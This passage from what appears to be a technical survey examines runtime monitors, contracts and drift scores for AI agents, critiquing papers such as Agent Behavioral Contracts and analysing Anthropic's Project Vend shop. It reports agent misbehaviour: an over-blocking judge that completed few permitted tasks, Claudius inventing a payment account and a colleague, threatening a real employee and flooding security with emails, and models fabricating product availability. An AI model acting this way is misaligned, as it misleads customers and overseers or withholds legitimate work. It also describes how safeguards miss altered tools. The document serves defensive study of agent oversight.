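A monitor can therefore stop an unapproved payment of the Alder Print invoice, but it can't make the agent pay on the due date. An agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so an operator who measures only violations will favour monitors that block too much. The LLM judge on SOPBench refused 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent it guarded completed only 24% of permitted ones. ContrAgent blocks much less, but it also depends on the agent to do the work. In the healthcare tasks, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try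 again after receiving the block message, although it was free to do so.

Schneider's result also assumes that the sequence of actions is enough to decide whether a run complies. This excludes some rules about influence, such as a ban on letting a confidential file affect a public room booking, because the actions in a single run can't show what the agent would have done without the file.

A monitor that can insert its own actions can enforce some liveness properties. It could send the confirmation itself after each refund, and AgentSpec's rules can trigger a preset action this way. This works if the developer knows in advance what the missing action should be. A monitor that paid every due invoice would need to work out the right amount and account, which is the job the company gave to the agent.

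A monitor without that power can still keep unfinished work from counting as finished. At the end of a session, ContrAgent lists all outstanding duties and prompts the agent to complete them. If the agent still doesn't, ContrAgent records a failure. Agent-C allows a run to reach its "safe" end only after all required follow-up calls, so a run without them must end another way, such as with an error.

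### What a deadline changes

A duty with no deadline can stay pending forever. But if the rule is "Pay the invoice by 30 June", an agent that hasn't paid by 1 July has broken it. Formally, the deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A monitor can still enforce the rule only if it can prevent the event that would break it.

ContrAgent can enforce a deadline counted in the agent's own actions. The formula

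G(refund → X confirmation)

requires the confirmation to be the very next action after a refund. If the agent proposes anything else, ContrAgent rejects it, so the agent can either send the confirmation or do nothing. Doing nothing still breaks the rule when the session ends.

A calendar deadline is harder to enforce because a monitor can't prevent it from passing. It can only warn someone in time, for example three days before an invoice is due. ContrAgent can test how much time has passed since an earlier event, but it runs its tests only when a new event arrives, so a deadline can pass unchecked while the agent is idle. The simplest remedy is a scheduled program that searches the ledger each morning for unpaid invoices and alerts a person, whether or not the agent is running.

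### Three layers and their combined probability

Checking a run against ContrAgent's contracts gives a definite verdict. In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues instead consider how likely a system is to stay safe when each safeguard sometimes fails. They propose three layers, each using information that becomes available at a different time. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms, with instructions not to disturb resting residents.

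- Before the robot observes anything, the user layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies.
- Once the robot has sensor data, the operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones it is certified for. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- While the robot moves, the functional layer limits its speed and force and stops it if someone steps in front of it.

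The guarantee of each layer is the assumption of the next. For instance, the operational layer assumes that the plan contains only authorised rooms, because the user layer guarantees this. The probability that all three guarantees hold is

P(safe) = *p_U* × *p_{O|U}* × *p_{F|OU}*

Here *p_U* is the probability that the user layer's guarantee holds. The second factor is the probability that the operational guarantee holds in runs where the user guarantee held, and the third is the probability that the functional guarantee holds in runs where both earlier guarantees held. If each factor is 0.95, the product is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so about one run in seven breaks at least one guarantee. The paper's example uses 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which also gives about 0.857. To reach 0.99 overall, each factor would have to be about 0.997.

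An operator who knows only how often each layer works on its own can guarantee less. Suppose the layers work in 95%, 90% and 92% of runs, so they fail in 5%, 10% and 8%. In the worst case, no two layers fail in the same run, so 23% of runs have a failure and the operator can guarantee safety in only 77%.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the paper reports no experiments. Real estimates would be hard to obtain for three reasons. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so an operator can't treat the steps as independent trials. If several layers use the same language model, a single weakness may make them fail together, so multiplying their separate rates would give the wrong answer. Each estimate also has a margin of error, and these margins accumulate when the operator combines the estimates.

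Testing the layers also takes a lot of data. Even if the runs are independent, it takes about 1,000 runs with no failures to show with 95% confidence that one layer works at least 99.7% of the time. A run counts towards testing a later layer only if the earlier guarantees held in that run. When the supplier updates the model, the operator has to start again.

Bensalem and colleagues claim that any adequate design must have these three stages. Their argument about timing is convincing for robots, since nobody can check a room before observing it. But they count one component that checks at three different times as three hidden layers, which makes the claim partly true by definition. For an agent that only pays invoices, the first two layers matter most, because a bank transfer involves no continuous movement to control.

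### When a tool no longer matches its contract

Any contract about tool calls also assumes that the tools keep doing what they did when someone wrote it. Gupta (2026), in *ToolContractGate*, published in October, ties each contract to an approved version of a tool's specification, a file that describes its operations and inputs. The contract stores a hash of the file. For every request, the software runs ten checks:

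| Check | Fails if | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | No contract exists under the given identifier | Block |
| Version | The request names a version that the contract doesn't allow | Block |
| Tool name | The request names a different tool from the contract | Block |
| Permissions | The caller lacks a required permission | Block |
| Input | The arguments don't fit the schema | Block |
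| Specification file | The file was missing or didn't match the stored hash at startup | Block |
| Side effects | The request declares stronger effects than the contract allows, such as writing instead of reading | Block |
| Confirmation | The contract requires confirmation and the request reports that there was none | Block |
| Size | The request is too large | Warn |
| Audit class | The request declares a lower audit class than the contract requires | Hold for review |

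Gupta tested the checks on 45 constructed cases, 35 unsafe and 10 safe. ToolContractGate detected all 35 unsafe cases. It blocked 29, held 3 for review and issued warnings for 3. A warning lets the call proceed, so ToolContractGate would have stopped 32. It allowed all 10 safe cases. Checking only the input schema detected 8 of the 35 unsafe cases. The average check took 0.18 milliseconds.

The perfect detection rate is unsurprising, because the unsafe cases broke the same conditions that the software checks. No case tested the hash. With only ten safe cases, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. ToolContractGate returns only a decision, so the software that runs the agent has to act on it.

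Most of the checks compare one declaration with another. If a request gives no information about side effects, ToolContractGate skips that comparison. A field reporting confirmation doesn't prove that a person confirmed anything. ToolContractGate computes the hash only at startup, so it won't detect later changes to the specification file until it restarts.

Gupta acknowledges a more serious limitation. The program behind a tool may start writing records while the tool's name, inputs and read-only declaration stay the same. The specification file is unchanged, so the hash still matches and the call can pass all ten checks.

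Other safeguards share this weakness. ProvenanceGuard would let the altered tool run unchecked, because nobody had marked it as a tool that makes changes. ContrAgent's refund rule would accept a policy check that had started approving everything. Gupta suggests testing how tools behave and monitoring them as they run, but has evaluated neither. An operator could, for example, call a supposedly read-only tool on a test account and compare the database before and after.

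## Agent Behavioral Contracts: combining rules with a drift score

ContrAgent's refund rules allow no exceptions, which suits rules about money. Companies also have rules about tone, cost and length that a language model will break now and then, and an agent that had to stop each time would get little done. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes contracts that tolerate small lapses if the agent repairs them quickly, and a score for how far the agent's behaviour has drifted. The paper is a February preprint by one author, a solution architect at the consulting firm Accenture.

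### Rules that an agent may briefly break

A contract in this scheme has four parts:

- Preconditions must hold before the agent starts. A payment agent might need access to the supplier register.
- Invariants are conditions on the state of the session at every step, such as "no message to an outsider contains bank details".
- Governance rules limit what the agent may do, for example through a spending limit or a list of forbidden tools.
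- Recovery procedures list corrective steps for a broken rule, such as prompting the model to rewrite its answer.

Each invariant or governance rule is either a hard or a soft constraint. Breaking a hard constraint even once breaches the contract, but an agent may break a soft constraint for a short time if it then recovers. Paying an unapproved account would break a hard constraint, while sending Alder Print a curt email would break a soft one. If a broken soft constraint has no recovery procedure, the monitor refers the problem to a person.

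Language models behave differently from run to run, so the contract sets a probability instead of demanding perfection. Let *C*_hard(*t*) and *C*_soft(*t*) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that the agent meets at step *t*. If the preconditions held at the start, two conditions apply to the whole session:

P[*C*_hard(*t*) = 1 at every step *t*] ≥ *p*

P[whenever *C*_soft(*t*) < 1 − *δ*, it is back to at least 1 − *δ* by step *t* + *k*] ≥ *p*

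Here *p* is the required probability, *δ* is the tolerated share of broken soft rules, and *k* is the recovery window in steps. Suppose *p* is 0.95, *δ* is 0.1, *k* is 3 and the contract has ten soft rules. In at least 95% of sessions, the agent must never break a hard rule. It may break one soft rule at every step, because meeting nine of the ten is enough. If it breaks two at step 10, it has until step 13 to get back to one. The window works like the ContrAgent deadlines that are measured in the agent's own actions.

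The soft condition limits how long a lapse lasts, but not how often lapses happen. An agent that breaks two soft rules at three of every four steps and recovers at the fourth still satisfies it. An operator who cares about frequency has to set a separate limit on it.

### From 36.6% to 95%

Bhardwaj uses a calculation to show why recovery matters. If an agent complies at each step with probability *q*, independently of the other steps, it completes *T* steps without a violation with probability *q^T*. At 99% compliance per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 36.6%.

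Now suppose that recovery repairs each violation with probability *r*. The chance of an unrepaired violation at any one step is (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), and the chance of at least one in the session is at most *T* times that. Therefore

P(the agent repairs every violation) ≥ 1 − *T*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

If recovery works 95% of the time, the bound is 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95. Bhardwaj describes this as the difference between an unreliable agent and a deployable one.

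However, the 36.6% is the chance of no violation at all, while the 95% is the chance that no violation goes unrepaired. In both cases, the agent breaks its rules once per session on average. Rewriting can repair a violation such as a curt draft, but not one such as a payment that has already been sent.

The 36.6% also depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. If 1% of sessions go wrong at every step and the rest never do, compliance per step is still 99%, but 99% of sessions are clean without any recovery. The 95% bound doesn't require independence, because it only adds up probabilities, but it does assume that 95% of repairs succeed. A model that has misunderstood a rule may well fail the second attempt for the same reason. In Bhardwaj's longer sessions, Mistral Large 3 recovered from only 17% of violations. With *r* = 0.17, the bound in the example is 17%, which is useless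 because it is lower than the 36.6% without recovery.

### The drift score and its equation

The drift score is a weighted sum of broken rules and unusual behaviour:

*D*(*t*) = *w_c* × (weighted share of rules broken) + *w_d* × JSD(*P*_observed, *P*_reference)

The second part is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's recent actions and those in a session known to be compliant. The weights add up to 1. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) gives defaults of 0.6 for rules and 0.4 for divergence. This sequel publishes formulas that the first paper withheld because of a patent claim that has since been withdrawn.

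Suppose an agent breaks two of 12 equally weighted rules and its mix of tool calls has shifted from 80% reads to 60%, a divergence of about 0.035. Its drift score is 0.6 × 0.167 + 0.4 × 0.035 ≈ 0.114. Breaking any one rule adds only 0.05, so a serious violation can go unnoticed in the total, as it can in the Agent Stability Index.

To predict how the score changes over a session, Bhardwaj uses an equation from physics, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

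d*D* = (*α* − *γD*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*

The constant *α* pushes the agent away from its contract. The term −*γD* pulls it back, more strongly the further it has drifted. The last term adds random noise of size *σ*. The push and pull balance when *α* = *γD*, so the score's long-run average is *α*/*γ*. If *α* is 0.02 per turn and *γ* is 0.2, that average is 0.1. The noise spreads the score around the average with a variance of *σ*²/(2*γ*), and the chance that the score exceeds the average by more than *η* is at most exp(−*γη*²/*σ*²).

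This is the paper's main theorem, and it follows from assuming that a pull back towards compliance exists. The same mathematics describes the temperature of a room with a thermostat. Only an experiment, not the theorem, could show that checking an agent's rules produces such a pull. The drift score can't exceed 1 by definition, so the condition the paper stresses for keeping average drift below 1, that *γ* is greater than *α*, adds nothing.

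Dongre and colleagues fitted a version of the same equation to conversations, where random variation around a fixed average could look like a pull toward that average. Bhardwaj's application has a further mismatch, because the theorem defines drift as only the divergence between actions and leaves out broken rules.

### The financial-advice experiment

The central experiment used seven models in 420 sessions of six turns each. Each model gave advice on ten tasks, such as retirement planning and paying off debts, and did each task three times with a contract and three times without. The contract had 12 rules that the experiment could score. The hard rules included a ban on leaking personal data and a requirement for risk disclaimers. The soft rules covered matters such as tone, confidence and cost. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the seven models being tested, judged all 12 rules in a single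 call after every turn.

With the contract, the model's prompt included the rules, and the monitor prompted the model to retry, at most once per turn, when it broke a soft rule. Without the contract, the model's prompt contained only a description of the job.

| Model | Hard compliance with contract | Hard compliance without | Soft violations per session with contract | Soft violations per session without |
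|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 6.07 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 6.50 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 6.10 | 0.03 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 0.989 | 0.986 | 6.77 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 5.23 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.882 | 0.838 | 6.83 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.57 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.973 | 0.961 | 6.15 | 0.10 |

Hard compliance was slightly better with the contract, but the difference was statistically significant only for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. Even for those two models, the monitor may not have contributed to the improvement, since putting the rules in the prompt should itself increase compliance. Separating the two effects would require a third group with the rules in the prompt but no monitor, like the one Ahn and Kim used for their investment briefings.

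Hard compliance is the average share of hard rules that the agent met at each turn. It differs from the guarantee's *p*, which concerns sessions with no hard violations. The paper doesn't report how many sessions had none, but with the contract, Claude Opus 4.6 still broke hard rules an average of 1.93 times per session, and Mistral Large 3 did so 4.23 times.

### Did the contract reveal violations or cause them?

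Surprisingly, soft violations were about 60 times as common with the contract as without it. Bhardwaj calls this the "transparency effect" and considers it the paper's central finding. He argues that an agent without a contract has no soft rules to break, so nobody notices its lapses until a contract exposes them. He compares this to adding tests to a program, which reveals bugs but doesn't create them.

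This explanation conflicts with Bhardwaj's description of the method. He states that the same evaluator scored both groups, and that he scored the uncontracted sessions by replaying their transcripts through it afterwards. If the agents had been breaking the soft rules all along, the replay should have shown about six violations per session, but it showed 0.10.

So either the contract made the agents break more soft rules, or the scoring treated the two groups differently. The published figures don't settle which. The six-turn sessions averaged about six soft violations, and for GPT-5.2, the reported mean and effect size are exactly what one would get if 28 of the 30 sessions had six violations and the other two had seven. This regularity makes it more likely that the agent failed the same rule once in every turn than that it had varied lapses in tone or helpfulness.

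A rule about cost could behave this way. The contract lengthens the prompt and each retry adds another model call, so the safeguard itself might push every turn over a cost limit. Missing data could also explain the result, because the evaluator reads named fields, such as a tone score, and may have counted a rule as met when its field was absent from the replayed transcripts. A count of violations for each rule would help to test both ideas, but the paper doesn't give one.

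The figures for the uncontracted sessions are also inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini have soft compliance of 0.987 and 0.993 despite zero soft violations, which should give a compliance of 1. The contracted results imply six soft rules, or 36 checks over six turns. At the average uncontracted soft compliance of 0.982, there should be about 0.65 violations per session, not 0.10. That is still far below 6.15, so the correction would only narrow the gap.

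The judge's accuracy is unknown too. Bhardwaj describes a plan for a human expert and a second model to check 7,200 of its decisions and promises the results in the discussion section, but that section doesn't include them. The planned check might not have explained the gap unless it compared the judge's errors in the two groups. Since he kept the full transcripts, someone could remove the signs of which group each came from, mix them, and score them all again with only 2,520 judge calls.

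Agent Behavioral Contracts acknowledges in its discussion section that the scores are relative to the contract, so an agent with a few shallow rules will score well however it behaves. That section doesn't cover the replay.

### Drift over 12 turns

In a second experiment, Bhardwaj doubled the sessions to 12 turns and ran four of the models 30 times with the contract and 30 times without. He predicted that drift would level off with the contract and keep growing without it.

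The second half of this prediction remains untested because the paper gives no drift scores for uncontracted sessions, on the grounds that drift is undefined without a contract. But the replay had already compared such sessions with the contract's rules, so at least the part of the score that counts broken rules could have been calculated.

In the six-turn experiment, every model's published drift score equals 1 minus the average of its hard and soft compliance, apart from rounding. For Mistral Large 3, that is 1 − (0.882 + 0.810)/2 = 0.154. Applying the same formula to the averages for uncontracted sessions gives a drift of about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for contracted ones. By the paper's figures, agents therefore drifted less without the contract, although all the doubts about the soft violations also apply to this comparison.

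The match also means that the published averages show no separate contribution from the mix of actions. Bhardwaj claims that this part of the score detected shifts before the agent broke any rules, which would be its main advantage over counting violations. The paper reports no separate values for it to support the claim.

With the contract, drift did not level off within 12 turns. GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the last turn. The other models followed a similar pattern.

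| Model | Average drift | Highest drift in any turn | Long-run level in the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.109 | 0.169 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.349 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.069 | 0.144 | 0.500 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.198 | 0.264 | 0.259 |

According to the equation, average drift should rise fastest at the start and then flatten as it approaches the long-run level, but these scores rose slowly at first and faster later. The fitted curves account for 49–75% of the variation, which the paper presents as confirmation, but many rising curves would fit 12 points that well. For GPT-5.2, the fitted pull is so weak that drift would take about 35 turns to get halfway to its long-run level. Two models have a fitted long-run level of exactly 0.500, which may be the highest value the fitting software allowed.

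According to the abstract, contracts keep long-run drift below 0.27. The highest score in any turn, 0.264, is consistent with this, but three of the four fitted levels exceed 0.27. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) already cites the framework for its "strict drift limits".

Soft violations also became more frequent. GPT-5.2 had 15.7 in 12 turns, compared with 6.07 in the six-turn experiment. If the first six turns were similar in both experiments, nearly 10 of the 15.7 occurred in the last six. Only Llama 3.3 70B kept a roughly steady rate.

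### Removing one part at a time

An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Bhardwaj tested five versions of the contract on the same four models, running 30 new sessions for each version on each model. The results for GPT-5.2 are typical. The reliability index in the last column combines compliance, drift, recovery and resistance to stress into one number, where 1 is the best score.

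| Version | Soft violations per session | Drift | Reliability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full contract | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0.949 |
| Hard rules only | 0.00 | 0.084 | 0.975 |
| Soft rules only | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0.741 |
| Drift monitoring only | 0.00 | 0.084 | 0.975 |
| No recovery | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0.741 |

Recovery did not change the number of soft violations, although the paper reports that it succeeded every time with the full contract. The software may have counted violations before the repair, which would explain this. The paper's description of the monitor supports that explanation, but its description of the experiments says that the corrected answer replaced the original in the scoring. If the counts come from before the repair, the user may have received a better answer, but the experiment didn't measure the improvement. Counts from before the repair would also mean that correcting the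 model in one turn did not stop it from breaking a soft rule in the next.

The index fell by about 0.21 without recovery. Compliance and drift were unchanged, so the fall must come from the part of the index that rewards recovery. It reflects the weight Bhardwaj gave to recovery in the formula, not the agent's behaviour. He acknowledges the related problem that the index rises when the soft rules are removed, because there is less to measure. An agent with no rules at all scored 0.975.

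The drift column is harder to explain. For each of the four models, drift is the same to three decimal places in all five versions, and the number of soft violations is the same in every version with soft rules. Bhardwaj takes this as evidence that drift monitoring works independently of the rules. But he describes the versions as separate sessions with different prompts, and a language model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. The drift score should also fall when the contract has no rules to break, because broken rules count towards it.

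The ablation used 3.11 million tokens for 600 sessions, or about 5,200 per session. The main experiment used about 24,500 per session of the same length. At that rate, 3.11 million tokens would cover about 127 sessions, close to the 120 needed for a single version. The results would make sense if all five versions had used the same set of transcripts, but the paper explicitly rules this out. The cause could be an error in the code or the description, and until someone finds it, the ablation can't show what each part of the contract does.

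A later test shows that a single index can rank models that break hard rules above one that doesn't. The documentation for AgentAssert, Bhardwaj's software for these contracts, reports a shopping session with each of three models. GPT-5.3 scored lowest, at 0.688, with no hard violations but 11 soft violations in 16 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.823 and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.813, although they broke a hard rule four and five times respectively in ten turns by making up product availability.

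### Logging a violation and blocking it

A hard constraint protects a payment only if the software enforces it. One of the paper's hypotheses was that the monitor would block forbidden actions before they reached the user. In the experiments, however, the monitor logged hard violations and let the session continue. Only soft violations led to another attempt. This is why Mistral Large 3 could break several hard rules in one session.

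The paper therefore does not test blocking. It does include a stress test of 720 sessions in which the user tried to make the agent misbehave at the third turn, for instance with an injected instruction or contradictory advice. With the contract, average hard compliance after the attack stayed at 0.911 or higher. Bhardwaj expected a significant drop without the contract, but the paper does not report hard compliance under attack for sessions without one.

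The current AgentAssert documentation states that hard violations halt execution. One function only reports a violation, while another raises an error that stops the program, so the developer has to call the second one before the payment tool runs. When a soft rule is broken, the version in the paper only reports the violation unless the developer has written a recovery procedure.

Checking an action against a contract with 12 rules takes less than 10 milliseconds. That excludes the hardest part, turning the agent's output into fields the software can read. A tone score, for example, needs a separate model, and the contract is only as accurate as that model. Contracts can also clash with other safeguards. The content filter on Microsoft's Azure service, which ran all the models, blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions because the rules contained words such as "prohibited". Bhardwaj switched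 to a weaker filter and reworded the rules.

### A perfect benchmark score and a cheaper test

Bhardwaj also built AgentContract-Bench, a set of 200 invented traces in areas such as healthcare and customer support. The software found every violation in them. But the traces already contain the fields that the rules refer to, so to detect personal data, for example, the software only has to check whether a field is set to "true". Bhardwaj acknowledges that the test is circular and shows only that the software applies its own rules consistently. AgentAssert now comes with 293 such traces and scores perfectly on all of them.

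To certify a real agent, an operator needs real sessions. The paper recommends a sequential test, which reassesses the evidence after each session and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Deciding whether an agent complies in 90% or 95% of sessions, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 159 sessions on average if the true rate is 95%. A conventional test of the same question would need about 290, so the sequential test saves a little under half, which is worthwhile when each session costs money or staff time. Bhardwaj compares the 159 sessions with 18,445 for a conventional method, but the larger number is for estimating the rate to within one percentage point, a much harder task.

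### Chains of agents

Companies often pass work from one agent to another. Suppose agent A reads the Alder Print invoice and agent B pays it. Bhardwaj's composition theorem gives four conditions under which two sound contracts make a sound chain:

1. A's output has the form that B expects.
2. If A has kept its contract and the handover worked, B's preconditions hold.
3. B's contract forbids nothing that A's contract permits.
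4. If A has to repair an error, the result still meets B's preconditions.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If A corrects the invoice amount after Ana has approved it, B may receive an approval for the wrong amount.

Since agents keep their contracts only some of the time, the theorem also has a version with probabilities. If *p_A* and *p_B* are the agents' chances of success and *p_h* is the chance of a correct handover, then

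P(chain succeeds) ≥ *p_A* × *p_B* × *p_h*

For a chain of five agents that each succeed 95% of the time, with four handovers that each work 98% of the time, the formula gives 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 71.4%. It assumes that once agent B has received a correct handover, its success doesn't depend on what happened inside agent A. Without any assumption about dependence, the guaranteed success rate falls to 67%.

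Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the independence assumption six months later, in a preregistered experiment with 18,000 two-agent tasks and no language model as judge. When both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one did.

The effect of this depends on the agents' roles. Suppose two agents each fail in 10% of cases. If the failures were independent, at least one agent would fail in 19% of cases and both in 1%. If they coincide as often as in the experiment, at least one fails in about 10.5% of cases and both in about 9.5%. A chain in which both agents must succeed therefore succeeds more often than the formula suggests (the first paper's main text states the opposite, but its appendix is correct). But if the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, both fail more than nine times as often as the operator would expect.

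The sequel offers a guarantee that doesn't assume that agents fail independently. It measures how often combinations of agents succeed together, then calculates the lowest reliability the whole chain could have, given those measurements. For one four-stage system, the guaranteed reliability was only 24.6% with ten measured quantities and 41.2% with fourteen. Replacing one of two identical models with a different model made their failures significantly less correlated, but choosing the replacement from another vendor brought no significant further improvement. A company that wants a second agent to check its payments should therefore start by running that agent on a different model from the first.

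## Project Vend: testing the three safeguards against a real agent's mistakes

Most of the tests so far used recorded runs, simulated customers or invented companies. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a small shop with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the model's mistakes in enough detail to work out which safeguards might have caught them.

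### A shop in an office

The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. Under its system prompt, the model had to make a profit by selling popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. This first phase lasted from 13 March to 17 April, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's article *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026).

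Claudius could search the web, send emails, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change the prices at the checkout. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit into the model's input. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The staff also acted as the wholesaler, without Claudius knowing.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products and refused orders for sensitive items, but the shop lost money. Anthropic shows the loss only as a chart, with the steepest drop when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes that it then priced below what it had paid. AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*, a newsletter post and a weak source, reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

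### Matching mistakes to checks

Anthropic does not report running the shop with provenance labels, a drift detector or contracts enforced by code, so the table matches safeguards to mistakes by analysing the published mistakes, not by experiment. The matching also benefits from hindsight, as does Ng and colleagues' survey of incidents.

| Mistake | Check most likely to catch it | Earliest moment | Data needed |
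|---|---|---|---|
| Telling customers to pay an invented account | Output contract | Before the message goes out | The shop's real account |
| Selling below cost | Output contract | Before the quote or price change | What each item cost |
| Bringing back discounts after withdrawing them | Output contract for the first new code, drift detection for the trend | Before the code takes effect, or after dozens of sales | The discount policy, or the profit on each sale |
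| Ignoring a profitable offer | A scheduled search for unanswered offers | A day or two after the offer | Customers' offers and suppliers' prices |
| Citing people and meetings that did not exist | Provenance | When the agent first mentions them | A complete message log |

### A payment account with no source

Claudius took payments through the app Venmo, and for a time it told customers to pay an account it had made up. A provenance search would find no source for the account. However, Claudius probably gave the account name in a chat message, which ProvenanceGuard would not check and PACT would treat leniently.

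A contract would be more reliable here. Code could search every outgoing message for a Venmo account and hold the message if the account wasn't the shop's own. Having software insert the account, so that the model never writes it, would be safer still. In the second phase, Claudius got a tool for creating payment links, which can do this.

Claudius's notes could also have weakened a provenance check. If Claudius had saved the invented account in its notes, a later search might have treated the note as a source, unless the provenance record included the note's origin.

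Comparing sales with receipts would eventually have shown that money was missing. But the refrigerator had no lock, so the missing money could also have looked like theft.

### Prices below cost

When employees started asking for tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without researching them and ended up selling some cubes at a loss. The rule against this is short:

*p*(1 − *d*) ≥ *c*

Here *p* is the listed price, *d* the discount and *c* the cost, including delivery. The rule has to include the discount. A cube that cost $80 and is listed at $100 looks profitable, but a customer with a 25% discount code pays only $75.

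The rule needs *c*, but Vedomosti reports that the first inventory system did not let Claudius look up what it had paid. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, so it must have known the prices, but a check could not access them. For items Claudius had not yet bought, a developer could add a rule similar to ContrAgent's, requiring Claudius to search for the supplier's price before giving a quote. Claudius would then have to issue quotes through a tool, because code can't easily recognise every quote in a chat.

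All three safeguards would have let Claudius charge $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that had it for free. The price was above cost but still a bad one, and Claudius kept it after a customer pointed out that the drink was free nearby.

### Discounts that came back

Customers talked Claudius into discount codes, lower prices and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when, by the employee's estimate, staff made up 99% of the customers. If all of them used it, an item that cost $1.00 and was listed at $1.30 would sell for about 98 cents on average. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

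A drift detector could track average profit per sale, but it would need many sales. If profit typically varies by about $1 from one sale to the next, reliably detecting a 50-cent fall would take about 63 sales before the change and 63 after it. One free tungsten cube could cost the shop more than 50-cent discounts on all 63 later sales combined. Claudius's announcement that it would end discount codes offered a much better reference point than past sales, since the correct number of new codes after it was zero. A contract could have blocked the first new code, but Claudius made the announcement in chat, and nothing in the software changed. Someone would have had to connect the decision to a setting that switched off the tool for creating codes.

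Provenance labels would have been hard to apply here. Letting only trusted people influence prices requires deciding who is trusted, and the customers worked for the company that owned the experiment. If they all counted as untrusted, a strict version of Fides might block any price Claudius set after reading a customer's request.

### An ignored offer

A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, passing up a profit of $85 before delivery costs.

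A monitor can't force an agent to act, and the agent's only action here was a polite reply that broke no rule. The missed profit would not appear in the accounts either. A separate program could collect every offer that names a price, look up what the item costs and send a person a list of the profitable offers still open after two days. The program would need a language model to recognise the offers, and the model would sometimes get them wrong.

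### A colleague who did not exist

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. It threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees pointed out that this was impossible, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

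Searching the message log for Sarah would have exposed the first false claim before it led to the others. A limit on emails per hour would have stopped the flood of messages to security. A rule that every promised delivery must match a booked restocking job would have covered the agent's promise to make deliveries in a blazer, even though it is unlikely that anyone would have written a rule about blazers.

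The episode ended when Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff explained that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered, but thinks the date may have helped it recover. If so, a safeguard that deleted the unsupported note might have prolonged the confusion.

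Some of the false information came from the experimenters, who had told Claudius, for instance, that it was using email when it was using Slack. A provenance check would normally classify such statements as trusted because they come from the developer.

### New tools and a chief executive

Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend* (2025), in December. By then the shop had newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), a customer database, better web research and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. A person still had to approve purchases. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and Claudius was running machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

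Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The procedure worked like a rule about the order of tool calls, but it was in the prompt and no code enforced it.

The supervising agent helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Afterwards, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in both cases the shop lost the entire revenue from the sale. A monitor that counted only discounts would have shown a large improvement, so a useful rule would have to limit all concessions together.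 Without the amounts, it's impossible to tell whether the shop gave away less overall.

Seymour rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Andon Labs' founders told the podcast Latent Space that Seymour was strict at first but gave in when Claudius described a customer's difficulties. They suspect that both agents still behaved like helpful assistants, regardless of their prompts. Both ran on the same model, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment showed how often such pairs can fail together.

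Seymour also made a mistake that a line of code could have caught. One of its messages gave a revenue target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80.

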